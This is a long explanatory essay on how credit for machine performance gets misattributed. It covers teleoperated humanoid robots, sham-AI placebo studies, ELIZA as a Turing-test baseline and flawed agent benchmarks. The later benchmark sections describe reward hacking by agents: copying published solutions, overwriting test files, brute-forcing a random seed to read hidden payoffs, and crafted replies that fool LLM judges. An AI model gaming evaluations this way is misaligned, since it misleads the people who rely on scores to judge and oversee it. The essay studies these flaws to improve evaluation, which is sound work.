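Later Optimus demonstrations have also drawn suspicion. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, one of the robots knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Online commentators thought a remote operator had just taken off a headset. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) says that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in headsets and motion-capture suits, so a robot acting alone might conceivably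 have copied the gesture from a recording of a worker removing a headset. The operator theory is simpler, but the video isn't enough to settle the question without further evidence, such as the operator's log from that afternoon.

Musk has said that other Optimus performances were autonomous, including a kung fu display beside the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. "Nobody was controlling it," he told investors. If he is right, there was no live operator, but the robot still may not have been reacting to Leto, since a robot can balance by itself while following prerecorded moves. Tesla now aims to deliver Optimus to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and the AI as the remaining difficulties.

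### Neo and the case for disclosed operators

1X has been more open about its operators. It began taking orders for Neo in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Its product page, *NEO*, says the robot "works autonomously by default". If Neo does not know a chore, the owner can schedule "Expert Mode", in which an employee guides the robot remotely.

Clumsiness is poor evidence that a machine is acting alone. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried a Neo before the launch, it nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). An operator in a headset was controlling it, and Fortune (2025) confirms that Neo did none of the test's tasks autonomously.

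Stern knew about the operator because the operator told her. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that 1X's launch video mixed autonomous and remotely operated scenes, and labelled two as autonomous, answering the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that every action labelled as AI was "100% autonomous". Labelling each scene is good practice, though viewers still have to trust the labels.

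Børnich also has practical reasons for using human operators. Their work becomes training data, and he told the Journal that without customers' data "we can't make the product better". An operator can also finish an unusual job that the robot would otherwise get stuck on. If customers know about the arrangement and choose when it happens, they are not paying for a machine they wrongly believe works alone.

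Kelley's calendar program also relied on a human helper at first, but its final test was run without one. The same kind of test would suit Neo, and the company's phrase "autonomous by default" is no substitute for it. If an owner gave Neo ten chores a week and it could do only two of them, with an expert doing the other eight, the phrase would still be accurate, but the automation rate would be 20 per cent.

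People have disagreed about how many chores Neo can do alone since its launch. Børnich promised that it would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped in 2026. Based on early reports, the NESS (2025) expected almost any real housework to need an operator. 1X later announced a "World Model" that learns from internet video and that the company says can turn any prompt into autonomous action, even with unfamiliar objects. In July 2026, Vargas (2026) praised the robot's new hands in *Home robots can already walk* but wrote that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

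DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, which reported that remote operators frequently steer robots that look autonomous in marketing videos. The original article is journalism, not an academic report as the headline suggests. It gives examples, and "frequently" is a reporter's judgement rather than a measured rate.

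DigiconAsia also writes that Neo "failed to complete basic tasks without human control" in a demo video, such as picking up a water bottle. This seems to refer to the Journal's test, in which a person controlled everything Neo did. Neo attempted nothing autonomously, so the test doesn't show whether it could have picked up the bottle by itself. Reporting this as a failure denies the robot credit without evidence.

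A company can be open with customers about its remote operators and still treat those operators badly. DigiconAsia describes Tesla staff working seven-hour shifts in headsets and motion-capture suits for $25 to $48 an hour, with complaints of neck pain and severe motion sickness. Miller argues that hiding such work lets companies take credit for what people did, and that machine autonomy is "a performance" rather than a real feature. Evidence from one laboratory does not support that general claim about autonomy. Engineers who spend two weeks repairing a robot make its success possible, but if the robot then opens a bottle under its own control, it has done so in the thin sense, however many people helped prepare it.

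### What makers state about their videos

In October 2026 the website Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers to see whether the video or the maker's page stated who was in control. The American company Figure claimed autonomy for three of its videos. Of the rest, one had partial labels, five had no statement, and one could not be checked. Ten hand-picked videos are too few to give a rate for the industry, and a missing label does not mean a person was operating the robot. Three of the five unlabelled videos came from Boston Dynamics, whose robots may well have been acting without an operator.

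Figure also published a rule for scoring its tests. If a person has to intervene for safety, the attempt stops and counts as a failure. Under this rule, its robot succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts across 30 homes that were new to it. The success rate was 9 per cent when the company left out pretraining on human video and kept everything else the same. These are the company's own measurements, but they are far more informative than a video could be, because the rule establishes in advance how to score an attempt in which a person helps.

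### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Remote staff can help a driverless taxi without driving it. In remote assistance, the car keeps control of its steering and brakes and sends a query when its software cannot determine something with confidence, such as whether cones have closed a lane. A person looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, and the car's software carries out the manoeuvre. Waymo, the largest American operator, describes its service this way.

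Remote operators have a good engineering reason to give advice instead of steering. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so even a short delay on the line makes remote steering dangerous, while a delay in answering a question only keeps the passenger waiting.

In early 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that some of this help came from staff in the Philippines. Miller cites a news report of the testimony headlined "Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines". If the staff only advise, the headline credits them with driving they did not do. Cutting the connection would show whether they drive the cars or only advise. A remotely driven car would lose its driver at once, while an assisted car would carry on until it reached a situation it could not handle alone.

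The automation rate for such a service depends heavily on whether it is measured by trips or by time. If a 20-minute trip includes one question that takes a person ten seconds to answer, the rate is zero by trips completed without help and over 99 per cent by time, though those ten seconds may have been the only difficult part of the trip. Neither figure is dishonest, but a company that publishes one should say which it is.

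### XPeng's robot and the Beijing half-marathon

People can also wrongly attribute a robot's behaviour to a person. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so smoothly that many viewers suspected it was a person in a costume. In response, the company cut open the covering on one of the robot's legs in front of an audience to show the machinery.

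Cutting open the robot's leg was convincing evidence that the robot on stage was not a person in a costume. It gave the audience a better look inside the machine than spectators of the chess-playing Turk ever got. But a modern operator can control a robot from outside it. A mechanical leg is equally consistent with a person steering from backstage, a walk programmed in advance, and software choosing each step. To tell these apart, XPeng would have had to switch off the robot's radio link and then put something unexpected in its path. A remotely operated robot would stop responding when the link was switched off, and a robot on a fixed routine would walk into the obstacle.

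Organizers of robot races have an incentive to establish before the start whether a person is controlling each robot, since it affects who wins. The 2026 Beijing humanoid half-marathon admitted both remote-controlled and autonomous robots and scored them differently. One way to do this is to multiply the times of remote-controlled robots. With a multiplier of 1.2, for example, a remote-controlled robot that finishes in 60 minutes is scored at 72 and loses to an autonomous one that finishes in 70.

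A multiplier encourages teams to build robots that run alone, without excluding those that can't yet. However, the organisers choose the multiplier, and it does not measure how much the person contributed. Steering may be worth far more than 20 per cent on a winding course and almost nothing on a straight one. Figure's rule is harsher, since any safety intervention fails the whole attempt, but its scores are easier to interpret. The race also needs officials who can check that a robot entered as autonomous has no operator, because the multiplier gives teams a reason to hide one.

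## Experiments in which people judge an AI that does nothing

In a sham-AI experiment, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them but give them a fake or random system. Unlike in the Nate and Tesla cases, no human does the work instead. The researchers compare the results with a condition in which participants believe they have no AI. The software does the same thing in both conditions, so any reliable difference must come from what participants believe.

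Ordinary trials of AI tools rarely compare a working system with a sham one. People know they are using an AI, so the measured benefit combines what the software did with the effect of what they expected from it. Medical researchers address the same problem by giving some patients a sugar pill. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that made this comparison.

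### Word puzzles with imaginary help

Kosch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled words. For the first, they recruited 369 people and analysed 255. Most of those they excluded had misunderstood the instructions. Everyone got the same 20 words in random order, with 45 seconds for each. One group knew they had no assistance. Another believed the software would choose an easier word after a mistake and a harder one after a correct answer. A third believed a neural network was reading their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and picking words to suit their stress level.

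The group with no assistance solved 70.6 per cent of the puzzles, the group with supposed error-based help 71.1 per cent, and the webcam group 67.6 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. People told the error-based story expected to do better, and they still rated themselves higher afterwards. The more elaborate webcam story had no clear effect on either rating.

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the puzzles had adapted to them. The average was 4.3 in the error-based group, 4.0 in the webcam group and 3.5 among people who knew that nothing was adapting. People in the error-based group could have checked the claim by watching what followed each mistake, but a short word sometimes followed a mistake by chance, and someone with a 45-second time limit is unlikely to keep count.

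For the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75 of them. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and half of the original 100 started with the AI. On average they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 in both conditions. Their forecast for the fake AI was accurate, but they underestimated how well they would do without it. Afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI.

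Higher expectations went with better performance, with correlations of 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but neither correlation shows that believing in the AI helped. People who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good score, which could explain the first correlation. The second avoids that problem by comparing each person with themselves, but participants made a forecast before each block of puzzles. Someone who had felt themselves improving or tiring in the first block could adjust their forecast for the second block, whatever they thought of the AI. The averages are better evidence because the researchers controlled who got the AI story and when. The story raised the average forecast by three puzzles and the average score by less than a fifth of a puzzle.

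### A fake AI that comes with a warning

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce the opposite effect by giving the AI a bad reputation. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed data from 64. About half read that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The rest read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. Everyone wore electrodes that supposedly let the AI adjust the pace of the task.

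Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to choose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. Each person did this 400 times, half with the AI marked "active" on the screen and half with it marked "inactive". They forecast their scores beforehand and estimated them afterwards. The average of these forecasts and estimates was 142 correct answers out of 200 when the AI was marked active and 130 when it was marked inactive. The effect size was 0.53, meaning the average gap was about half as large as the typical spread between individuals' gaps. People who had read the warning were about as optimistic as the others.

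Unlike Kosch and colleagues, Kloft and colleagues also found a difference in performance. Participants responded in 604 milliseconds with the AI active and 611 with it inactive, an effect size of only 0.12. They were right 90.1 per cent of the time with it active and 89.4 per cent with it inactive. Practice had a larger effect on speed, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. In the model, participants gathered evidence faster when the AI was active and waited for slightly more of it before answering, which would explain why they were both quicker and more accurate.

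It is less clear that belief in the AI caused this. After learning of the deception, 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had been somewhat suspicious and 10 said they had not believed in it. The speed advantage did not depend on these answers. Kloft and colleagues treat this as a sign that the effect is robust, but a placebo ought to work less well on people who don't believe in it. The word "active" may instead have made everyone more alert. The answers may also be unreliable, because people who have just heard that an AI was fake may not want to admit that it fooled them.

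In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description and then predicted how well they would do. Of these, 44 could continue however badly they answered questions about the description, and they expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. The other 46 had to answer every question about the description correctly before continuing, and they expected fewer than three more, a difference that could be due to chance. So the negative description seemed not to lower expectations partly because some people had not taken it in. But even those who had passed the check expected to be somewhat faster and better overall with the AI. One participant wrote that AI models improve people's performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same".

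In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They described it as a plain mouse in one condition, as one with predictive AI in another, and as one guided by a wrist sensor in a third. They also staged a minor setup error to make the AI more believable. The students expected to do better with both AI versions, but their speed, accuracy, workload and usability ratings did not differ reliably across the three conditions.

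This does not contradict the 7-millisecond gain, because the researchers chose the number of students to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed one as small as Kloft and colleagues found. Together, the experiments are good evidence that merely mentioning AI raises expectations, but weak evidence that it improves performance.

### Seeing an AI in random behaviour

People in other studies even described specific things that a non-existent AI had done. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, asked 21 students to play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice, for 20 minutes each. They told the students that one session had an "adaptive AI" that would adjust the game world to the player's skill. In fact, the game generated a random map in both sessions.

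Players scored the supposedly adaptive session 119.9 on a questionnaire about immersion, and the other session 111.9. They disagreed about what the AI had done. Eleven found the supposedly adaptive session harder and ten found it easier. One player wrote that the AI "put me into a safer environment". Another had ignored a lone spider on the first night and thought this was why three attacked on the second.

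These players noticed real differences between sessions, because the maps were different, but they mistook the cause. Denisova and Cairns write that every participant believed in the AI by the end, but in their own questionnaire ten said the game had learned from them and five thought it had not.

Comparing two sessions may have encouraged players to look for differences, so Denisova and Cairns ran a second study in which 40 people played only once. Half were told about the AI, and their immersion scores were again higher (124.2 against 116.0). They were also more inclined to agree that the game changed when they did too well or too badly (3.2 on a five-point scale, against 1.9). But even players who had heard nothing about an AI gave an average rating of 3.05 to a statement that the game produced things according to their character's needs, so random events can look like a response to the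 player even without a misleading description.

Denisova and Cairns (2019) noted in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* that real adaptation also improves players' experience. A developer who tests an adaptive game only against an ordinary one would therefore credit the software with some enjoyment that came from telling players the game adapts.

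Deliberate testing does not always expose a random system either. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A dial called the E-meter supposedly measured how positive or negative the writing was. It actually moved in a random direction for each word longer than four letters, so it seemed to ignore words like "the". The median accuracy rating from users was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

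Several users experimented with the dial. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the dial rise both times, and concluded that it recognised nice words. Others made excuses for its errors, such as that they hadn't written enough for it to work with. One user called it somewhat inaccurate because it had missed a negative event, then called it "rather accurate" a sentence later.

This study is much weaker evidence than the game experiments. It had only 12 participants, and the researchers changed the system between the first four. Every participant was told that the dial was intelligent, so the study can't show how much that description mattered. A dial that drifts up or down at random will also end up on the correct side for about half of its users, giving them some reason to call it accurate. Participants could have discovered that the dial was random by typing the same paragraph twice.

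### Politeness, short sessions and real gains

Participants may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Ratings of immersion or usefulness are especially vulnerable to this. Kloft and colleagues reply that half of their participants had read that the AI would make things worse, so politeness should have lowered those participants' ratings. That answers only part of the objection, since participants may assume that researchers who build an AI want it to succeed, even after reading that it will make things worse. A more convincing test would let people give up part of their fee to keep the AI switched on, because those who paid would probably not be doing it out of politeness. None of these experiments included such a choice.

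The sessions were also short. The letter task took about 17 minutes, and nobody used a sham system for weeks, as they would a product. Kosch and colleagues found that ratings fell after people had done the 40 puzzles, but by about as much with the fake AI as without it, so ratings stayed higher with the fake AI. Longer use might still correct the mistake, or it might give people more coincidences to remember.

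Some of the benefit may also be real. A person can actually react 7 milliseconds faster, or enjoy a game more, and be wrong only about the cause. The AI contributed nothing in the thin sense of agency, because removing it while keeping the announcement would have changed nothing.

That error matters to anyone deciding whether the software is worth having. Suppose reaction times fall from 611 milliseconds with no AI to 590 with a working assistant, an apparent saving of 21 milliseconds. If a sham version brings the time down to 604, the software itself accounts for only 14 of them. Misplaced confidence can also be dangerous. Kloft and colleagues describe earlier work by Villa and others, who found that people with high expectations of a sham system took greater risks, although it gave them no help.

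### ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, have included the chatbot ELIZA in several such tests. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, uses fixed rules to spot keywords and turn the user's own words into replies, often questions. It writes its own replies, so it is not inert, but it has no understanding for a judge to detect.

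The table gives the share of conversations in which judges decided that the partner was human. In the 2026 test, each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the person.

| Test | ELIZA | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public website | 22% | GPT-3.5 20%, GPT-4 49.7% (best prompts) | 66% |
| 2024, paid participants | 22% | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
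| 2026, person and machine together | 23% | GPT-4o 21%, Llama 3.1 56%, GPT-4.5 73% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

On its own, GPT-4's score of 54 per cent could mean either that it imitates people well or that the judges were careless and guessed. Careless judges would also have called ELIZA human about half the time, but these judges did so in only 22 per cent of conversations. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) therefore decided in advance that a model could pass only if judges did no better than chance at detecting it while reliably detecting ELIZA. The scores for real people are also needed for comparison, because judges took about a third of them for machines. GPT-4's score was roughly 70 per cent of the way from ELIZA's to that of real people.

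An earlier online game, "Human or Not?", had no such baseline. Its players took bots for people about 40 per cent of the time in two-minute chats. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, objected that the players might have been inattentive. They ran GPT-4 with one of that study's prompts in their own five-minute test, and it scored 21 per cent, a point below ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The score comes from only 43 games, so the two are effectively tied, but that is still a poor result for a model that had seemed fairly convincing.

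Some judges in the 2023 test thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and was probably a person being difficult, so its score doesn't measure gullibility alone. Their reasoning may help explain why ELIZA scored slightly above GPT-3.5, which was far better at conversation but had the recognisable manner of an AI assistant.

The baseline also helps compare tests over time. Machines can appear to improve because they imitate people better or because the judges have become worse. ELIZA's score has barely moved, so worse judges are unlikely to explain the rise in the best model's score from 50 to 73 per cent, although the 2026 format makes that comparison rough. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 has since also passed a version of the test. A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*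 (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), used 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems across six kinds of task.

Whoever wrote the models' prompts deserves some of the credit for these scores. GPT-4.5 got its 73 per cent when a prompt told it to play a particular kind of young person. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused transcripts from the test and found that judges had picked out the real person 69 per cent of the time when the models had no such persona, and 40 per cent when they did.

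Critics also say the tests are too easy. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that success in a short, simple version shows only that developers can optimise an AI for a test at which people perform badly. Five minutes was at least long enough for most judges to detect ELIZA. Hager and colleagues found no simple link between the length of a conversation and how often judges were right, but none of the conversations lasted longer than five minutes, so this is weak evidence of what an hour of questioning would reveal.

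The judges who chose ELIZA had missed evidence that was available to them. When Hager and colleagues gave the transcripts to two recent language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both identified ELIZA every time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was the most accurate judge overall at 89 per cent, but its accuracy against ELIZA was only 59 per cent because it looks for statistical patterns of modern language models that ELIZA's text lacks.

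## Benchmark scores earned by doing nothing or seeing nothing

A null agent does nothing or always gives the same output. Developers of automatic tests can use one as a baseline, much as Jones and Bergen used ELIZA. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On several well-known benchmarks, a program with no ability would score much higher than the near-zero result that readers of the scores tend to assume.

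### The airline agent that never replied

The benchmark τ-bench tests whether an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, can handle customer service. Another program plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of flight bookings or shop orders. Afterwards, a scoring program compares the final database with the one correct handling would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for particular text.

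Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never reads the request also leaves it unchanged, so both pass if the task doesn't require particular text in the reply.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that stopped immediately, without doing anything, passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent that copied the entire database into its reply did slightly better than the one that did nothing, passing 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks, because a few tasks required only that certain text appear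 in the answer.

τ-bench also has a stricter measure that credits a task only if the agent succeeds on all of several attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as the number of attempts goes up, but the null agent is perfectly consistent, so its score stays at 38 per cent. A measure meant to penalise unreliable agents therefore increases the null agent's lead.

The GPT-4o agent could still carry out some legitimate requests, which the null agent could not. But a score below 38 per cent means that it failed some of the tasks the null agent passed, probably by making changes the policy forbade. An airline would want to know separately what share of legitimate requests an agent completed and what share of forbidden ones it refused. The null agent would get 0 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second.

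Requiring proof that the agent looked up the booking before refusing would not be enough, because an agent that looked up every booking and then refused every customer would still pass all the impossible tasks. Reporting the two scores separately would expose that agent as well.

### Ten benchmarks checked against a list

Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark needs task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that an agent passes only if it did the task. A programming benchmark lacks outcome validity, for example, when incorrect code can pass its tests.

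The two are not always easy to separate. You could say that the silent airline agent got the right result without the ability, or that it failed a customer who never got an answer and the scoring program was wrong to pass it. Zhu and colleagues present this flaw as a failure of task validity in their introduction but list it under the outcome checks in their detailed assessment. The developers could try to repair it by changing the tasks or the scoring.

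Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, added a third part on how developers report results, and applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers chose the ten for popularity and variety, so the results don't give a failure rate for benchmarks in general. But leading AI companies cite many of these tests when they announce new models.

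| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching, and an AI judge that accepts an empty reply when a question has no answer | Up to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% possible with no task solved |
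| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer, browser tasks) | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld flaw led to the opposite mistake. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked as designed, so an agent could do what the task asked and still get no credit.

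One item on the checklist is whether the developers published the score of a trivial agent. Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, got the point, for reporting how well a search engine performed. A null agent makes no calls to a model and finishes immediately, so computing and time can't explain why the other nine left this out.

### Repairs since 2025

Some developers have fixed their benchmarks. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications. One of its checks gave credit for an attack if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. They corrected it, along with a second flaw that had added about 10 points.

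The repairs to τ-bench are harder to judge. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, list it among the benchmarks that have had outside audits and repairs, but they still checked the official scores of its successor, τ²-bench. They had built a system that writes scoring programs automatically and needed reliable scores to compare it with. Before relying on a benchmark's official scoring program, they ran it on a correct solution, incomplete solutions and an empty run, and discarded wrong attempts that it had accepted.

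A third version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the changes affected the customers' instructions and the expected actions but not the written policy. Cao looked for cases where the policy is ambiguous and the benchmark accepts only one reading. One clause in τ²-bench lets an agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents tended to read this as a condition and withheld the compensation when the customer had changed nothing, but the benchmark required them to pay it. On one such task, three models made 12 attempts in total and failed them all. Leaving out the seven ambiguous tasks would raise GPT-5's airline score from 60.0 to 64.5 per cent.

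The third version also gives opposite answers to two tasks that depend on the same ambiguous clause. Its changes may have made the scoring fairer to agents that attempt the tasks, but they did not clearly address the scores that agents earn by doing nothing.

Repairing a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates, averaged over many agents, for individual tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, before and after an update. On one task, a fault had left the scoring program without a correct answer to compare with, so it accepted work that the repaired version rejects. The pass rate fell from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent after the update. On another task, the pass rate rose from 5 to 80 per cent, so the old version had probably been failing agents for reasons unrelated to their ability.

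### Constant answers and AI judges

Many benchmarks with open-ended questions use a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. It got a win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each reply with one from a reference model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Real models with scores like those would have ranked at or near the top.

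The researchers had crafted the constant reply to mislead the judge, and it worked even though they had not seen the benchmark's questions. The null model did nothing but return that reply, so the researchers earned the score, much as the people who wrote the personas earned part of GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test. The experiment is good evidence that a dishonest developer could have cheated, but it gives little reason to think that honest developers' models were getting scores they hadn't earned.

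*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is more worrying for honest developers because its answers needed no such skill. Some consisted only of punctuation. In the worst case, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, accepted punctuation as a correct answer 35 per cent of the time. A model could produce such an answer by accident and, if the judge's verdicts were used as rewards during training, learn to repeat it. Judges that the researchers had trained to resist such answers accepted almost none of them.

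GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do much better. Anyone who uses one can test it by mixing blank answers in with the real ones.

### Requiring a real agent to beat an empty run

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turned the null agent into a rule for choosing metrics. Let f be the metric and ε some margin greater than zero. The metric is fit to be a headline figure only if

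f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent),

where the reference agent is one that really attempts the task. They add that nobody should let a system train or tune itself against a metric that fails this test, since the system might learn to do nothing.

They arrived at the rule after their own metrics misled them. Their agent translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a different database product. One metric ran the original and the translation, compared what they printed, and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity score of 1.0. The original Oracle code printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces they tested, so an empty migration, with no translated code, matched on those 11.

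*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the real agent with an empty migration. The empty migration got 11 exact matches out of 20 and averaged 0.55, while the real agent got one exact match and averaged about 0.15. The agent must therefore have lost marks on at least ten of the pieces where an empty output was correct. The empty migration also beat the agent on every other headline metric the team had published up to then.

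The rule is easy to apply and catches gross errors, but whether a metric passes depends on which reference agent the evaluator picks. With GPT-5 as the reference, the metric for the airline tasks would pass, because GPT-5 scores 60 per cent and a null agent scores 38 per cent. An agent could still earn more than a third of the marks by staying silent. A failing metric can therefore start to pass merely because agents have improved. Publishing the null agent's score beside every result would avoid the problem.

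In other tests, doing nothing is the right thing to do. Suppose a safety test counts how often an agent refrains from deleting files it was told to keep. A null agent scores 100 per cent, which no real agent can beat. The rule would bar this figure from being the headline, which seems right, because a team that cared only about it would end up with an agent that did no work. But the figure is still useful next to a measure of how much work the agent finished.

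A metric that passes the rule may still reward a trivial method. In their later study, Grynets and colleagues wrote a program that used no language model. It found the most similar training example, copied its answer, and scored 0.222 for agreement with the reference answers, compared with 0.163 for the best system with a language model. The program did so well partly because 72 per cent of the test items shared a reference answer with a training item. When the researchers split the data to prevent this overlap, its score fell to 0.119. A null agent would not have revealed the problem, because it copies nothing.

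### Shortcuts and unearned credit

An agent can also get a high score by working hard at something other than the intended task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "protocol validity" for the requirement that nobody can earn the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the files an agent can read, the websites it can visit and the program that marks its work.

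The HackDetect audit method looks for a chain of three steps: expose, exploit and mislead. Suppose a benchmark asks an agent to repair a real program, and the developers' own repair is on a public website. The benchmark has exposed the answer. If the agent finds the repair and copies it, it has exploited the exposure. If the benchmark then awards marks for repairing software, the score is misleading. An agent that could have found the answer but never looked has not exploited the exposure, so its score is still valid.

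HackDetect examines the records of finished runs. A language model acts as the judge and has to point to specific evidence for each step, such as a file the agent opened or a line in the marking program's output. Where there is a fair comparison, the researchers also work out how much the shortcut was worth:

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0 per cent) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions. In most of these, the agent had found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. A shortcut existed in 24 of the 36 research and engineering tasks in AutoLab (66.7 per cent), but the agent did the work properly in some of them anyway, so the two percentages are not comparable.

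The rates for the other benchmarks ranged from zero to 21.7 per cent. Five of those sets contained only runs that the researchers had picked because they looked suspicious, so their rates are poor evidence of how common the problem is. In a check against 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge missed nine of the 38 that had copied a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 that had worked out the answer.

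One run in the audit involved no shortcut by the agent. A WildClawBench task was to summarise a book chapter. The agent opened the chapter, stopped, and submitted nothing. The benchmark's own validity check marked the submission as invalid, but its scoring program still gave it full marks. Shao and colleagues recorded the agent's engagement with the flaw as "none" and the gap as 1.00, the largest possible.

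At the other extreme, they built a test to see what a determined agent might do. The task was to learn by trial and error which of several options paid best. The payoffs came from a random-number generator whose starting value the agent could work out. One agent tried about 200,000 starting values until it found the right one, then calculated the hidden payoffs and chose the best option every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, while an honest strategy scored about 0.4. Like Clever Hans, the agent deserves credit for an ability, but not the one the test was supposed to measure.

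| Case | Did the agent exploit a flaw? | Was the score misleading? | Would a null agent have revealed the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agent on an impossible airline request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Empty chapter summary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search for the random generator's starting value | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoLab database task with the answers left readable | No | No | No |

In the last case, the benchmark had left the expected results in a file the agent could have read, but the agent never opened it and wrote a working program. Dismissing the agent's score because of the benchmark's flaw would deny it credit for work it did.

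Running a null agent reveals points awarded for doing nothing, but it can't reveal active shortcuts, such as searching for a starting value or looking up a paper. To find those, an evaluator has to close the suspected shortcut and run the same agent again. In another of the constructed tests, an agent had to work out which variables in a data set caused which others, and the data happened to list causes before their effects. An agent that assumed this order scored 0.639, against 0.018 for one that did not. Shuffling the columns removes the clue without changing the difficulty of the real problem.

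The remedy also depends on who was responsible. Training an agent to be honest might stop it from searching for starting values, but it would do nothing about the empty summary, because the agent had not tried to gain anything.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six visual question-answering benchmarks, three of them medical. They left out the images and videos and did not mention that anything was missing. They defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images or videos divided by its accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and the medical ones were near the top.

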